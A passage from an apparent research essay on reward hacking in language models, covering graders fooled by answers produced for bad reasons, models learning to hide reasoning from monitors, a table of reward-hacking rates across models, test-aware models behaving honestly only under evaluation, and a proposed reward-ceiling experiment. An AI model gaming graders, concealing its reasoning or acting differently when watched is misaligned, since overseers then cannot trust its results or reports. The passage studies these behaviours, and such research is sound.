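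The experiment shows only that this effect is possible. It used supervised training on selected answers, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. But it means that a grader that catches every bad result could still accept answers produced for bad reasons.

Scoring the model's reasoning as well as its final answers might help. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, an exact checker scored a model's explanations along with its answers. After 150 training steps, the true score on tasks outside the training set had risen from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. But few real tasks can be checked so exactly. If a developer instead punishes suspicious reasoning whenever a monitor detects it, the model may learn to hide that reasoning. Byrnes sees the same problem in punishing lies.

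### How often current models hack

The security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents exploit the scoring of a task instead of completing it, over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

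| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Such differences between models of the same period suggest that modern training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent hacking. They don't show which developers used reward ceilings, KL penalties, better graders or inoculation prompts, so we can't tell from them which of these methods works.

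The rates also depend heavily on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier comparison of 13 models, used tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. It found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Twenty-five scenarios can cover only a small part of what agents do.

A low rate of hacking may also reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. A reward-seeking model that recognises a test for cheating will behave honestly in it, because the test rewards honesty. We can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is such a model from its 0.8 per cent rate, which measures only how often it hacked in Gray Swan's scenarios.

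### Matched models with different ceilings

No experiment has yet measured reward-seeking in models that differ only in their reward ceiling. Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same hackable tasks, giving each copy a reward with no ceiling, a ceiling that only hacks can reach, or a ceiling that honest work reliably reaches. A fourth set of copies could have a KL penalty and no ceiling. Each condition would need several runs because AISI's results varied so much between two runs of the same model.

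At regular intervals, the researchers would measure the gap between copies with opposite beliefs about the grader. A single measurement against the user's preferences would take 120 fine-tuned copies, to cover four conditions, five runs of each, three points of style and two directions. Højmark and colleagues trained 144 for o3. The researchers would also give the models tasks with no visible grader, and chances to give up reward in the current episode for reward in later ones.

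A reward ceiling that honest work can reach would probably reduce hacking during training, and less hacking might itself reduce reward-seeking. To separate this from any direct effect of the ceiling, the researchers could add a group with no ceiling and with the hacks disabled. If this group and the low-ceiling group ended up with the same small gap, the absence of hacks would be enough to explain it. If the low-ceiling group had a smaller gap, the ceiling itself would have affected what the model pursues. If the gap grew equally in every group, the ceiling would have changed how the models earned their reward but not how much weight they gave the grader.
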